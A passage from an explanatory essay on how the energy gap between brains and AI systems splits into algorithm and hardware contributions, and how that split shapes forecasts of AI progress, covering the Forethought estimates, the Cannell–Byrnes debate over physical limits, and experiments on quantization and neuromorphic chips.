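2. Outlet *i* of tree *j* leads to collecting channel *i* if the entry in row *i* and column *j* of *A* is 1. If the entry is 0, the outlet leads to a waste channel.
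3. The operator pours one unit of water into tree *j* if the *j*th number in *b* is 1, and none if it is 0.
4. Gravity carries the water down. The operator measures the amount in each collecting channel, multiplies it by *n* and rounds to the nearest whole number.

Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and both numbers in *b* are 1. Each tree splits its unit of water in half. The first tree sends one half to channel 1 and the other to waste, while the second sends one half to each channel. Channel 1 collects 1 unit and channel 2 collects half a unit. Multiplying by 2 gives 2 and 1, which is the correct answer.

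The system saves energy because water adds up as streams merge. Up to *n*<sup>2</sup> trickles flow through the system, but the operator lifts at most *n* units of water, to a height that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Each column therefore takes energy roughly proportional to *n*, so a full matrix of *n* columns takes roughly *n*<sup>2</sup>. Building the tubes also takes about *n*<sup>2</sup>, but only once for each matrix *A*.

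Valiant describes a second machine for a simpler kind of matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result records only whether there is at least one match. Blocks sliding on a frictionless surface represent the entries of the matrix. Once the machine finds a match in a row, it can clear away the remaining blocks in that row. It has more time to move the blocks further along the row, so it can move them more slowly. Halving a block's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, so distant blocks take very little energy to clear. He includes the machine mainly to show that such physical algorithms are not hard to find.

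Both machines rely on idealised classical physics. It assumes that the tubes have no friction, that a builder can make each splitter accurate to much better than one part in *n*<sup>2</sup> (one in a million for *n* = 1,000), and that the resources needed to measure a quantity grow only with the logarithm of the precision. These assumptions fail near the scale of atoms, where water can't be divided further and precision takes far more resources. Valiant thinks light would be the most practical material, because good beam splitters already exist, but he notes that the scheme fails when a share of 1/*n* is about a single photon.

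Random variation would cause trouble sooner. Each photon takes one branch or the other by chance, so the number reaching a channel fluctuates by about its square root. The number of photons per input must grow as *n*<sup>2</sup> to tell each whole-number answer from the next. A full multiplication has *n*<sup>2</sup> inputs, so the energy of the light grows as *n*<sup>4</sup>, which is worse than the digital method for large enough matrices. If an error of about 1% is acceptable, around 20,000 photons per input are enough for a typical result, whatever the size of the matrix. The advantage therefore extends to much larger matrices for an algorithm that tolerates noise, as neural networks often do.

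Where Valiant's assumptions hold, his machine can be tabulated in the same way as brains and transformers. The entries below show how energy use grows, counting each digital operation or unit of lifted water as one unit of energy.

| Growth of energy with *n* | On a digital computer | In tubes of water |
|---|---|---|
| **One multiplication at a time** | *n*<sup>3</sup> | *n*<sup>3</sup> |
| **Split the flow and let it merge** | *n*<sup>3</sup> | *n*<sup>2</sup> |

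A digital simulation of the tubes takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> operations because it has to calculate what happens at every splitter. Pouring water separately for each multiplication also takes *n*<sup>3</sup> units. Changing only the algorithm or only the substrate therefore saves nothing, but changing both cuts the energy by a factor of *n*. The whole saving is in the interaction term, which is −3 for matrices with 1,000 rows and −6 for matrices with a million. If the brain uses the physics of its cells to compute in a similar way, even a split that is correct for a small task would be wrong for a large one.

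## How the chosen split drives forecasts

If most of the energy gap comes from the algorithm, better software could make AI far more capable on existing chips. If brains are already close to the best that physics allows, machines that match them will have little room left to improve. Forecasters have built detailed arguments on both premises, and these arguments depend on how they estimate the brain's computing power in the units used for computers.

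### Twelve orders of magnitude from software

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the think tank calls a rough research note, estimates how far AI could improve if AI systems took over AI research. It measures progress in effective compute, which is actual computation multiplied by software efficiency. An algorithm that needs half as many FLOP for the same result doubles the effective compute of every chip.

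Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. Better chips could add about 2 within current technology, or about 6 if they approached the Landauer limit. Building more chips could add 5 using solar energy captured on Earth. Software would therefore contribute about one order of magnitude more than better chips and more chips combined, even if chips approached the Landauer limit.

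The first five of the 12 orders of magnitude come from a comparison with people. Forethought puts a human's lifetime learning at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 30 years. It estimated that training GPT-6, which was still hypothetical in March 2025, would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, assuming the model would be as large a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. If each FLOP were as useful in the model as in the brain, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn.

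The other orders of magnitude come from possible improvements on human learning. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a range for each improvement.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More training data for a network as large as the brain | 10–100,000 |
| Training only on relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better-quality material | 3–300 |
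| An algorithm free of the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able | 3–10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3–30 |
| Faster communication between copies than language allows | 3–10 |

Multiplying these together gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might be counted twice. Adding the first 5 orders of magnitude gives a range of 9 to 15, and Forethought's figure of 12 is the midpoint.

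The largest factor in the table relies on a scaling law for language models, under which the best ratio is about 20 tokens of text per weight. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses but takes in only about 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second, so by this rule it is badly undertrained. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best ratio for a brain could be completely different.

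The factor for physical constraints partly reflects how algorithm and hardware interact. Neurons send signals slowly, can't reuse one weight in several places, and adjust each synapse using only local information. An algorithm on silicon can avoid all three limits. But Davidson and Houlden also point out that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, which researchers working only on software could not do. Moving to silicon might therefore lose some efficiency as well as gain some, and a range of 3 to 100 excludes a net loss.

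Also, not all of these gains reduce the energy gap, which compares systems at the same performance. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more capable AI could become with a fixed amount of training computation. They think there may be much less room to reduce the computation needed for a fixed capability, since no software could train a human-level system with the computation GPT-4 uses for one step of output.

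### How the brain's rating sets the split

The five orders of magnitude that Forethought attributes to software depend on the estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but the energy totals do not. A 20-watt brain uses 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> joules in 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. A training run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP uses 10<sup>16</sup> joules on chips that perform 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J, Forethought's figure for current hardware. The machine therefore uses 500,000 times as much energy to learn as the brain does.

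To split this ratio, let *R* be the brain's rating in FLOP/s. The software factor is the machine's training computation divided by the brain's, or 10<sup>29</sup> / (*R* × 10<sup>9</sup>). The hardware factor is the brain's FLOP/J divided by the chip's, or (*R* / 20) / 10<sup>13</sup>. Multiplying the two factors cancels *R*. The ratings below cover the range Carlsmith finds plausible from modelling the brain's mechanisms.

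| Brain's rating | Software factor | Hardware factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>7</sup> | 0.05 | 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>5</sup> | 5 | 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>3</sup> | 500 | 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> |

With the lowest rating, chips are already 20 times as efficient as neurons, so software accounts for more than the whole gap. With the highest, software and hardware contribute almost equally on a logarithmic scale. If the rest of Forethought's estimate stayed the same, its software headroom would change from 12 orders of magnitude to 14 with the lowest rating and 10 with the highest.

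The rating is more than a choice of units if it is treated as a prediction. Forethought's argument depends on a program that could use 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to learn as well as a person does. If such a program is possible, the software gain is real, and developers could get it without new chips. But nobody has written the program, so the rating is a guess about how much compute the brain's algorithm would need on silicon.

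The cortical simulations described earlier give a much less favourable figure for that pairing, since they used about 45,000 to 450,000 times as much energy per synaptic event as the brain. At that rate, simulating 10<sup>9</sup> seconds of a whole brain's activity would take 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules, so replacing the assumed training run with the simulation would cut energy use by a factor of 1.1 to 11. A better program, if one exists, might save far more.

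### Replacing the assumed training run

The computing hardware at the New Carlisle site would need almost four months at its full estimated capacity to use 10<sup>16</sup> joules (about 2,800 gigawatt-hours), and would complete 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in that time only if every chip ran at its peak. Davidson and Houlden assume a smaller run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP for the first AI that can fully automate AI research. This reduces the gap with human learning from five orders of magnitude to four, and they allow a range of two to six.

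Outsiders can't easily check either assumption. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that data on the computation used to train models since 2024 are scarce. But Zador and colleagues estimated in 2026 that a frontier training run uses around 50 gigawatt-hours, or 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules. That is 9,000 times what a brain uses in 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, rather than 500,000 times.

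At 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J, this energy would be enough for 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The software factor then falls to 180,000, 1,800 or 18 for the three ratings, while the hardware factors stay the same. With Forethought's rating of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the software gap is a little over three orders of magnitude instead of five. The total software headroom would fall from 12 orders of magnitude to about 10, assuming that each FLOP in today's models is as useful as one in a brain.

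The chip's rating also affects the split. In their worked example, Takahashi and Hayashi assume 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/J in practice, one-fortieth of the peak figure. At that rate, 50 gigawatt-hours is enough for 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so at the brain's middle rating the software factor is 45 and the hardware factor is 200. A developer could settle the uncertainty about the chip by publishing how many operations its training run used, but no such record exists for the brain.

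The cortical simulation's energy use also looks worse against the 2026 estimate. Simulating 10<sup>9</sup> seconds of brain activity would take 5 to 50 times as much energy as the training run. Someone relying on the simulation would conclude that the transformer is the more efficient algorithm on silicon and that copying the brain would bring no gain.

### From headroom to speed

Davidson and Houlden use their estimate of headroom to forecast a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software and the improved systems then do even better research. Their model starts when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, and it holds the amount of computing hardware fixed from then on.

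At the start, software progress speeds up by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Whether it then accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *T*(*S*) is the time needed to double software from level *S*, then

*T*(2*S*) = *T*(*S*) × 2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

Here *p*, which has a median of 0.3, measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work in parallel. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. *r* starts at a median of 1.2, falls by a fixed amount with each doubling, and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do.

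The assumed distance to that limit, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, therefore determines how long progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden treat this distance as 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates and convert each year into four doublings. With the median *r*, progress stops accelerating after about 4 doublings if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, about 7 doublings if it is 11 orders away, and about 11 doublings if it is 16 orders away.

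Ten extra orders of magnitude of headroom raise the final level enormously, but they raise progress in the first year by only about 60%. With the other settings at their medians, Davidson and Houlden's equations give about 19, 26 and 31 doublings in that year for the three distances. The two researchers assume that software has recently doubled every three months and provided half of all AI progress, so eight doublings equal one ordinary year of progress. The first year would then contain about 2.4, 3.2 or 3.9 years of progress. Changing the brain's rating by a factor of 100 moves the headroom by only two orders of magnitude, so it affects the first year even less.

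When Davidson and Houlden vary all the settings together, they find a roughly 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. They warn against trusting the exact numbers and say the distance to the limit is especially uncertain.

### The efficient-brain argument

In the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell uses the brain's efficiency to argue for slower change. He reasons that if brains were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits of energy efficiency, hardware could improve by about that much after machines matched brains, and an intelligence explosion might compress decades of that progress into a short time. If brains are already near the limits, building a machine that matches them will use up most of the possible improvement, leaving little for a sudden takeoff.

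Cannell estimates that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limits for its size. He puts its power at 10 watts and calculates that sending signals reliably along all its fibres takes at least about 1 watt, while operations at its synapses take another 0.1 to 1 watt. A smaller brain would have shorter fibres and use less energy, but be harder to cool.

There is a similar trade-off between speed and power. Cannell calculates that a device built like the brain and running at its speed of about a thousand steps a second would use 10 watts. It would use 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. Each step uses the same energy in all three cases, so the available power limits how fast the device can think.

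Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, gave a more cautious version of the claim, that brains are near the frontier for practical 10-watt computers. The word "practical" matters because estimates of how far the brain is from the limit differ by several orders of magnitude depending on which designs one allows.

### Two ways to count the least energy

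Forethought derives its hardware limit from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bit erasures per joule. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to include intermediate steps. This gives a hardware limit of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's 10<sup>13</sup>. A brain rated at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J, which is 5.8 orders below the limit. At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, it would be only 3.8 orders below.

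Cannell's minimum is much higher because he assumes that synapses multiply with analogue signals. Such a signal consists of many separate charge carriers, and random variation in their number limits its precision. He estimates that multiplying with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each, or 10,000 electronvolts in total. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt.)

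*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023), a LessWrong reply, objects that physics does not require the multiplication to be analogue. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs at most 0.32 electronvolts, about 30,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

The choice between an analogue and a digital minimum explains most of the difference between the two estimates of headroom. Rubin uses about 0.2 picojoules (1.25 million electronvolts) for an 8-bit multiplication and addition at its peak. That is about 2 orders of magnitude above Cannell's analogue minimum and 6.6 orders above the digital one. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a synaptic event uses 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules, which puts the brain one to two orders above the analogue minimum and about six above the digital one.

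DaemonicSigil and Cannell also disagree about the energy needed for reliability. Heat can flip a bit, so a reliable bit needs a larger energy barrier than the Landauer limit suggests. Cannell counts the energy of that barrier as lost each time a computer erases the bit. DaemonicSigil replies that a machine could in principle recover most of it. Cannell agrees, but says that neither conventional computers nor the brain do this.

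Cannell accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", which excludes reversible computers. These avoid erasing information, so the Landauer limit does not apply to each operation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert said that physicists who study the energy of computation now mostly regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter. That supports Cannell's decision to set it aside. However, the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020).

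### The energy of a wire

The longest dispute was about wires, because moving signals takes much of the energy in both chips and brains. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit from the one before. If each copy loses between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt, moving a bit one millimetre takes roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (0.01 to 0.1 picojoules). Real chips use about that much, which Cannell takes as strong evidence for his model.

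Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, argues that no such minimum exists. Information can move without being erased, and all the data on Earth travels around the Sun each year using almost no energy. When one end of a short wire changes voltage, the rest changes almost at once, so the wire does not copy a bit from segment to segment and has no separate bits to overwrite.

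In Byrnes's account, wires waste energy because they use the same voltage as transistors. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Changing a wire's voltage means charging or discharging it against the surrounding metal, which takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage. Running wires at about 700 times the voltage they need therefore takes about 500,000 times the energy.

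This account also explains why Cannell's figure matches real chips. At 500 millivolts, with typical wire spacing and half the bits differing from the one before, the standard formula gives about 11 femtojoules per millimetre. Both models predict roughly the same energy at today's voltages, so the match doesn't favour either. Measurements at lower voltages could distinguish them, since Byrnes's formula predicts that halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter, with no minimum set by the wire's length in nanometres. His reasoning uses standard electronics and seems stronger.

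But reaching such low voltages would be difficult, because engineers would need either a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or a new switch that works at around 1 millivolt. One candidate for such a switch is a miniature mechanical arm that carries many electrons' worth of charge, so a small voltage can move it. Byrnes thinks several approaches are physically sound, and some have worked in laboratories, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

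The two sides predict similar hardware for the next few years. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI that current chip technology could improve about 200-fold, and Cannell thought in 2022 that GPUs were a factor of 10 to 100 from their practical limits. The two sides differ over what might follow. If advanced AI could quickly develop a new kind of switch and the factories to produce it, Cannell's limit would not hold for long.

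### Better algorithms on the same hardware

Even if Cannell were right about hardware, software could still improve. In a comment on his post, Byrnes describes a route to a fast takeoff that requires no improvement in chip design. Developers might first match some of the brain's abilities with inefficient algorithms that draw hundreds of kilowatts. Capability could then rise quickly through better code, more training or more chips. Another commenter compared Cannell's method to asking how much brain one needs to simulate one brain, since the answer is one brain however wasteful brains are.

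Cannell replies that the brain's circuits are efficient too. People can recognise an object in 0.1 to 1 seconds. Each step between groups of neurons takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain needs between a dozen and a hundred steps, which he considers close to the minimum. He also points out that artificial networks trained on natural images develop features like those in the first visual area of the cortex. Evolution and engineering search in different ways, so he takes their similar results as evidence that both have found nearly the best solution.

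Byrnes isn't persuaded, because neurons are so slow that evolution could never have used some algorithms. A method with 1,000 sequential steps would take neurons about 10 seconds, too long to recognise a predator, while a chip could finish it almost instantly. Extra steps can also save other resources. For example, a program that has to calculate a sine in two clock cycles needs a huge table of stored answers, but with 200 cycles it can work out the answer using almost no memory.

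Cannell responds that algorithms with many sequential steps usually have to fetch data from distant memory, which takes more energy than the algorithms save. Parallel circuits that keep memory close to the arithmetic are usually more efficient once that energy is included. Byrnes suggests that a machine could combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast sequential one and use each where it works best.

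Cannell's evidence is strongest for early vision, where neuroscientists understand the circuits fairly well, and much weaker for reasoning or planning. A small number of steps shows that the brain is quick, but not that it uses the fewest operations or the least energy. The agreement between brains and artificial networks also counts for less because engineers borrowed the idea of neural networks from biology. Cannell describes his case about software as "softer and less quantitative" than his case about hardware.

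Cannell also expects large software gains before machines match the brain. In 2022, he estimated that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in a month or less, for about $1 million. At his figure of 1 megawatt, a month's training would use 0.72 gigawatt-hours, about one-seventieth of Zador and colleagues' estimate for a frontier model. Cannell and Forethought agree that software limits machines now, and disagree mainly about how much it can improve after machines match the brain. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, while Cannell expects only limited room for improvement.

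### Whether energy limits AI at all

Energy efficiency may be the wrong thing to compare. One commenter on Cannell's post points out that birds fly very efficiently per calorie, but jet fuel is cheap enough for less efficient planes to beat them on speed and price. The brain evolved when food was scarce, whereas a computer can use 200 watts at almost no cost. A computer's processing power is also far easier to expand than a brain's, for example by adding a second GPU.

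Cannell's figures support this objection. He estimates that an AI agent with a brain-sized network would need about 1 kilowatt, 100 times his figure for a brain. Electricity and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year. Renting the hardware, with power included, would cost between $5,000 and $20,000 at 2022 prices. Another commenter replied that $2,000 a year is nothing for a machine that can do a person's job, and Cannell agreed that electricity would probably not constrain the first such systems much.

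He thinks energy matters more for the total number of agents. A billion agents would draw a terawatt, about a thousand times the capacity of the New Carlisle site. Power stations and chip factories take time to build, so efficiency would limit how fast a large population of agents could grow. One commenter on DaemonicSigil's post dismissed this, arguing that developers can just make more GPUs. Cannell answered that in 2023 NVIDIA was producing fewer than a million top GPUs a year, and even a tenfold increase would take time.

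The two sides describe different stages. An inefficient system can transform a field of research if a few thousand copies are enough, because their electricity is cheap compared with researchers' salaries. Replacing much of the world's work would take far more copies, and a hundredfold difference in efficiency would then greatly change how many power stations are needed.

### Software gains that need more computation

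Forethought treats software and hardware as separate sources of improvement, so it can add their orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues question that assumption. Researchers usually model capability *C* as algorithmic efficiency *A* times training computation *T*. But some algorithms help only large training runs, as the comparison of LSTMs and transformers showed. For an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues use a different formula:

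*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *A* and *T* are both 1,000, so *C* is a million. Making the algorithm ten times as efficient doesn't change *C*, because there isn't enough computation to take advantage of it. Using ten times as much computation with the old algorithm raises *C* tenfold, and doing both raises it a hundredfold. On a logarithmic scale, half of that hundredfold gain therefore comes from the interaction between the two changes. With a fixed amount of hardware, Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude of software improvement would not increase *C* under this formula once *A* had caught up with *T*.

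Cunningham and colleagues also give the counterargument that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their computers to keep growing. If hardware stopped growing, researchers, or AI systems doing their work, would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent. Past gains would then understate what is possible on fixed hardware, though nobody knows by how much.

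Davidson and Houlden partly account for this problem. Researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and a software intelligence explosion would have no new scales to explore. They therefore lower their estimate of *r* from about 3 to 1.7, before reducing it further to 1.2. If most software gains need growing hardware, that correction is too small, and *r* could start below 1.

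In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether AI progress had begun to sustain its own acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their estimate, progress would accelerate without more hardware or researchers if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported working four times as fast with AI after the company's models had gained about 16 points. That works out to 9% a point, less than the required 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the effect.

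The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the authors expect the effect to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The test does not compare anything with a brain. Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on how much better models help researchers and how quickly good ideas run out, and both are measurable inside AI companies. The brain is relevant mainly to how far progress could go before it stops.

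### What Hinton's and Chirimuuta's views predict

Geoffrey Hinton distinguishes digital computers from mortal ones, which use less power but can't easily share what each machine learns. This implies that AI could far surpass people without closing the energy gap, because digital copies can easily share what they learn. If Hinton is right, the hardware that saves the most energy would also slow the spread of knowledge between machines, so developers would have a reason to keep paying for digital computers' power. A forecaster then could not add the energy savings of mortal hardware to Forethought's software gains, some of which come from copies working together.

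His view would look wrong if engineers built analogue devices that saved most of the energy and could still exchange learned weights, or if they found an efficient way to copy knowledge between devices that differ.

If Mazviita Chirimuuta is right, no feasible digital computer will reproduce all human abilities by following the brain's own procedures. On her view, the brain's abilities depend on chemistry that a FLOP count leaves out, so the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of a human lifetime doesn't describe a program that engineers could run. The brain would then not be evidence for the first part of Forethought's software headroom. Other algorithms might still achieve the same saving, but researchers would need other evidence for them.

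She doesn't predict that AI will stop improving, and she doesn't estimate how much can be gained from software. Her view is compatible with both fast and slow forecasts for machines that don't imitate people.

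## Which splits can be used, and for what

Forethought uses the gap between machines and people to predict how far software could improve. That prediction combines three questions: what explains the present gap, how much a particular change would gain now, and how much improvement is still possible. Each question needs its own evidence, and a split that answers one may not help with the others.

### Three questions about one gap

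Suppose a machine uses 10,000 times as much energy as a brain on some task. For simplicity, suppose also that energy use is separable, with a factor of 1,000 from the algorithm and 10 from the hardware. The algorithm then accounts for three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The table adds invented figures for the other two questions.

| Factor (invented) | Algorithm | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
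| Contribution to the present gap | 1,000 | 10 |
| Saving from the best change available now | 1.5 | 3 |
| Headroom | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

The best new chip saves twice as much energy as the best new program, and hardware has far more room to improve in the long run, but someone who saw only the top row might spend everything on software. The rows differ this much because each compares today's machine with something different: a brain, a machine that engineers could build now, or the best possible machine.

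In this example, energy use is separable, so the brain's algorithm would save a factor of 1,000 on the chip. The headroom for algorithms is therefore at least 1,000. It could be far larger, and it might be decades before anyone finds the better algorithm. Without separability, we couldn't infer even that minimum, because the brain's algorithm might save nothing on a chip.

Headroom also depends on what one wants to improve. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) estimate that switching one modern transistor takes 30–50 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule), about 100 times their practical minimum for reliable logic. But a digital multiplication and addition involves thousands of switching events, and they put the energy use of today's AI systems at 10–100 picojoules per operation,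 including data movement. Their target for new hardware is 100 to 10,000 times lower. They argue that better digital switches alone can't reach this target, and that it would require a different way of multiplying, such as an analogue circuit that moves only a few packets of charge.

The starting point also matters. The Rubin GPU's peak figure of about 0.2 picojoules is only 2 to 200 times the same target.

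### Changing one thing from today's position

The most useful split for an engineer is a one-sided swap, which changes only the algorithm or only the hardware of an existing system. It shows how much energy that change saves compared with the current system. It doesn't require an estimate of how much energy a brain's algorithm would use on silicon, or a silicon system's algorithm on a brain, and it doesn't assume that energy use can be separated into algorithm and hardware parts.

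*From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) gives an example of new software on existing chips. The experiment ran a language model with 70 billion weights on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, first with 16-bit numbers and then with 8-bit ones. Energy for the same set of prompts fell by 42%, from 1,883 to 1,086 kilojoules. Part of the saving may come from using fewer GPUs, since the 8-bit version needs about half the memory.

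*The 1/W Law* (2026) keeps the model fixed and changes the chip. It projects that Llama-3.1-70B would produce 2.8 times as many tokens per watt on the B200 as on the H100, largely because the newer chip can hold more requests in memory at once. That would save about 65% of the energy per token, well above the median saving of 35% that Chung and colleagues measured under matched limits on response time. The measured figure is the better guide for an operator with such limits.

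The result of a one-sided swap holds only under the conditions of the test. With one large model on eight H100s, Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit numbers used up to 56% more energy than 16-bit numbers in batches of 8 to 16 requests. Converting between formats added work, and small batches left the faster arithmetic units underused. The 8-bit version saved energy only in larger batches. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports that a GPU producing tokens often waits between steps while drawing about 120 watts, so faster arithmetic has little effect on total energy use.

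The swap also has to keep performance the same. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of models on multi-step tasks. On one business query over a million rows of data, the 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token than the 8-bit version but 29% more per completed task. It must therefore have produced about 50% more tokens for each task it completed.

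The numerical precision that uses the least energy per completed task can change with the load. In *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs* (2026), 8-bit numbers used the least energy per verified task when four AI agents shared an 80-gigabyte GPU, but 16-bit numbers used the least with sixteen agents.

### A saving that depends on the chip

In a sparse network, many weights or signals are zero, so a chip that skips the zeros does less computation. Pierro, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity*, applied this to S5, a network that processes a sequence step by step. Their version removes background noise from speech. They deleted 90% of its weights, set many of its signals to zero and converted it to fixed-point numbers, which are simpler than floating-point ones. They then ran it on Loihi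 2, Intel's neuromorphic chip.

The comparison was a smaller dense version with similar sound quality, run on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power GPU. The sparse network on Loihi 2 used 13 microjoules per token (here a short slice of sound), while the dense one on the Jetson used 1,936, or 149 times as much. The sparse network needs half as many multiplications, so most of the difference must come from something other than the amount of arithmetic.

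Lower precision helped on only one of the two chips. Loihi 2 can't run the network without fixed-point numbers. On the Jetson, Pierro and colleagues found that their fixed-point version saved neither time nor energy, so they used 32-bit floating-point numbers there. They point out that better software might improve the Jetson's result.

The factor of 149 can't be split between network and chip because the dense network was not measured on Loihi 2, nor the sparse one on the Jetson. Other experiments suggest that sparsity has very different effects on the two kinds of hardware. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) estimates that, on the same Loihi chips, a sparse language model with 370 million weights would use 3.5 times less energy per token than a dense one when reading a prompt, and 5.4 times less when writing.

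*When Spike Sparsity Does Not Translate to Deployed Cost* (2026) compared five sparse spiking networks with five matched dense ones on the Jetson Orin Nano. The sparse networks were slower and used more energy because the software still did the dense calculation. The tasks differed and the Loihi savings are estimates, but together these results are good evidence that sparsity does not by itself save a fixed amount of energy.

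The comparison between Loihi 2 and the Jetson also depends on how the sound arrives.

| Microjoules per token | Loihi 2 | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| One stream, processed as fast as possible | 13 | 1,936 |
| One live stream, with a token every 8 milliseconds (estimated) | 1,128 | 3,720 |
| Stored recordings, with 256 at once on the Jetson | 50 | 1.6 |

With live speech, both chips are idle most of the time, and the power they draw while idle reduces Loihi 2's advantage from 149-fold to about 3-fold. With a large batch of recordings, the Jetson uses about 30 times less energy than Loihi 2. Mamaluy and colleagues also say that the energy advantage of digital neuromorphic chips depends on the workload. These chips use ordinary digital transistors and save energy mainly by skipping work and moving less data.

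Some kinds of sparsity don't help, even on Loihi 2. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), inputs that were half zeros shortened one phase of processing by 28%. But updating a single stored example took as long as updating all of them, because the chip had already read the synapses.

GPUs can gain from sparsity if programmers write new software for it. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained transformers in which over 99% of the signals were zero in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. Standard sparse software for GPUs can be slower than multiplying all the zeros. With purpose-built software, the models ran up to 20.5% faster, a very small gain compared with the number of operations skipped.

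### Reporting joint changes as joint

Engineers often co-design an algorithm and a chip, developing each to suit the other. The 149-fold saving on Loihi 2 is an example. The combined figure is useful to anyone who could adopt both the sparse network and the chip, even if the saving can't be split between algorithm and hardware.

Google's figures for its Gemini assistant show how a split can hide a match between algorithm and hardware. According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), the energy used for the median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. The paper attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines, which leaves almost nothing for new chips. But it also says that Google designs its models and its TPU chips together. Some of the 23-fold gain might therefore be lost on another company's chips.

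The 33-fold figure also doesn't hold the quality of answers constant. Google ranks its models by energy per prompt and takes the figure for the model that serves the median prompt, so this figure can fall when prompts move to a smaller model. The 33-fold drop is good evidence that Google now uses much less energy for a typical prompt, but the factor of 23 is weaker evidence about algorithms in general.

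In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) propose a ten-year research plan centred on co-design. Their goal is to make AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient, which means roughly doubling efficiency every year. They conclude that neither hardware nor algorithms alone are now sufficient to drive progress. New algorithms often depend on what hardware can do, and new hardware brings little benefit until algorithms adapt to it. This is a reason to set the target for the whole system, but it doesn't show that a 1,000-fold gain is achievable.

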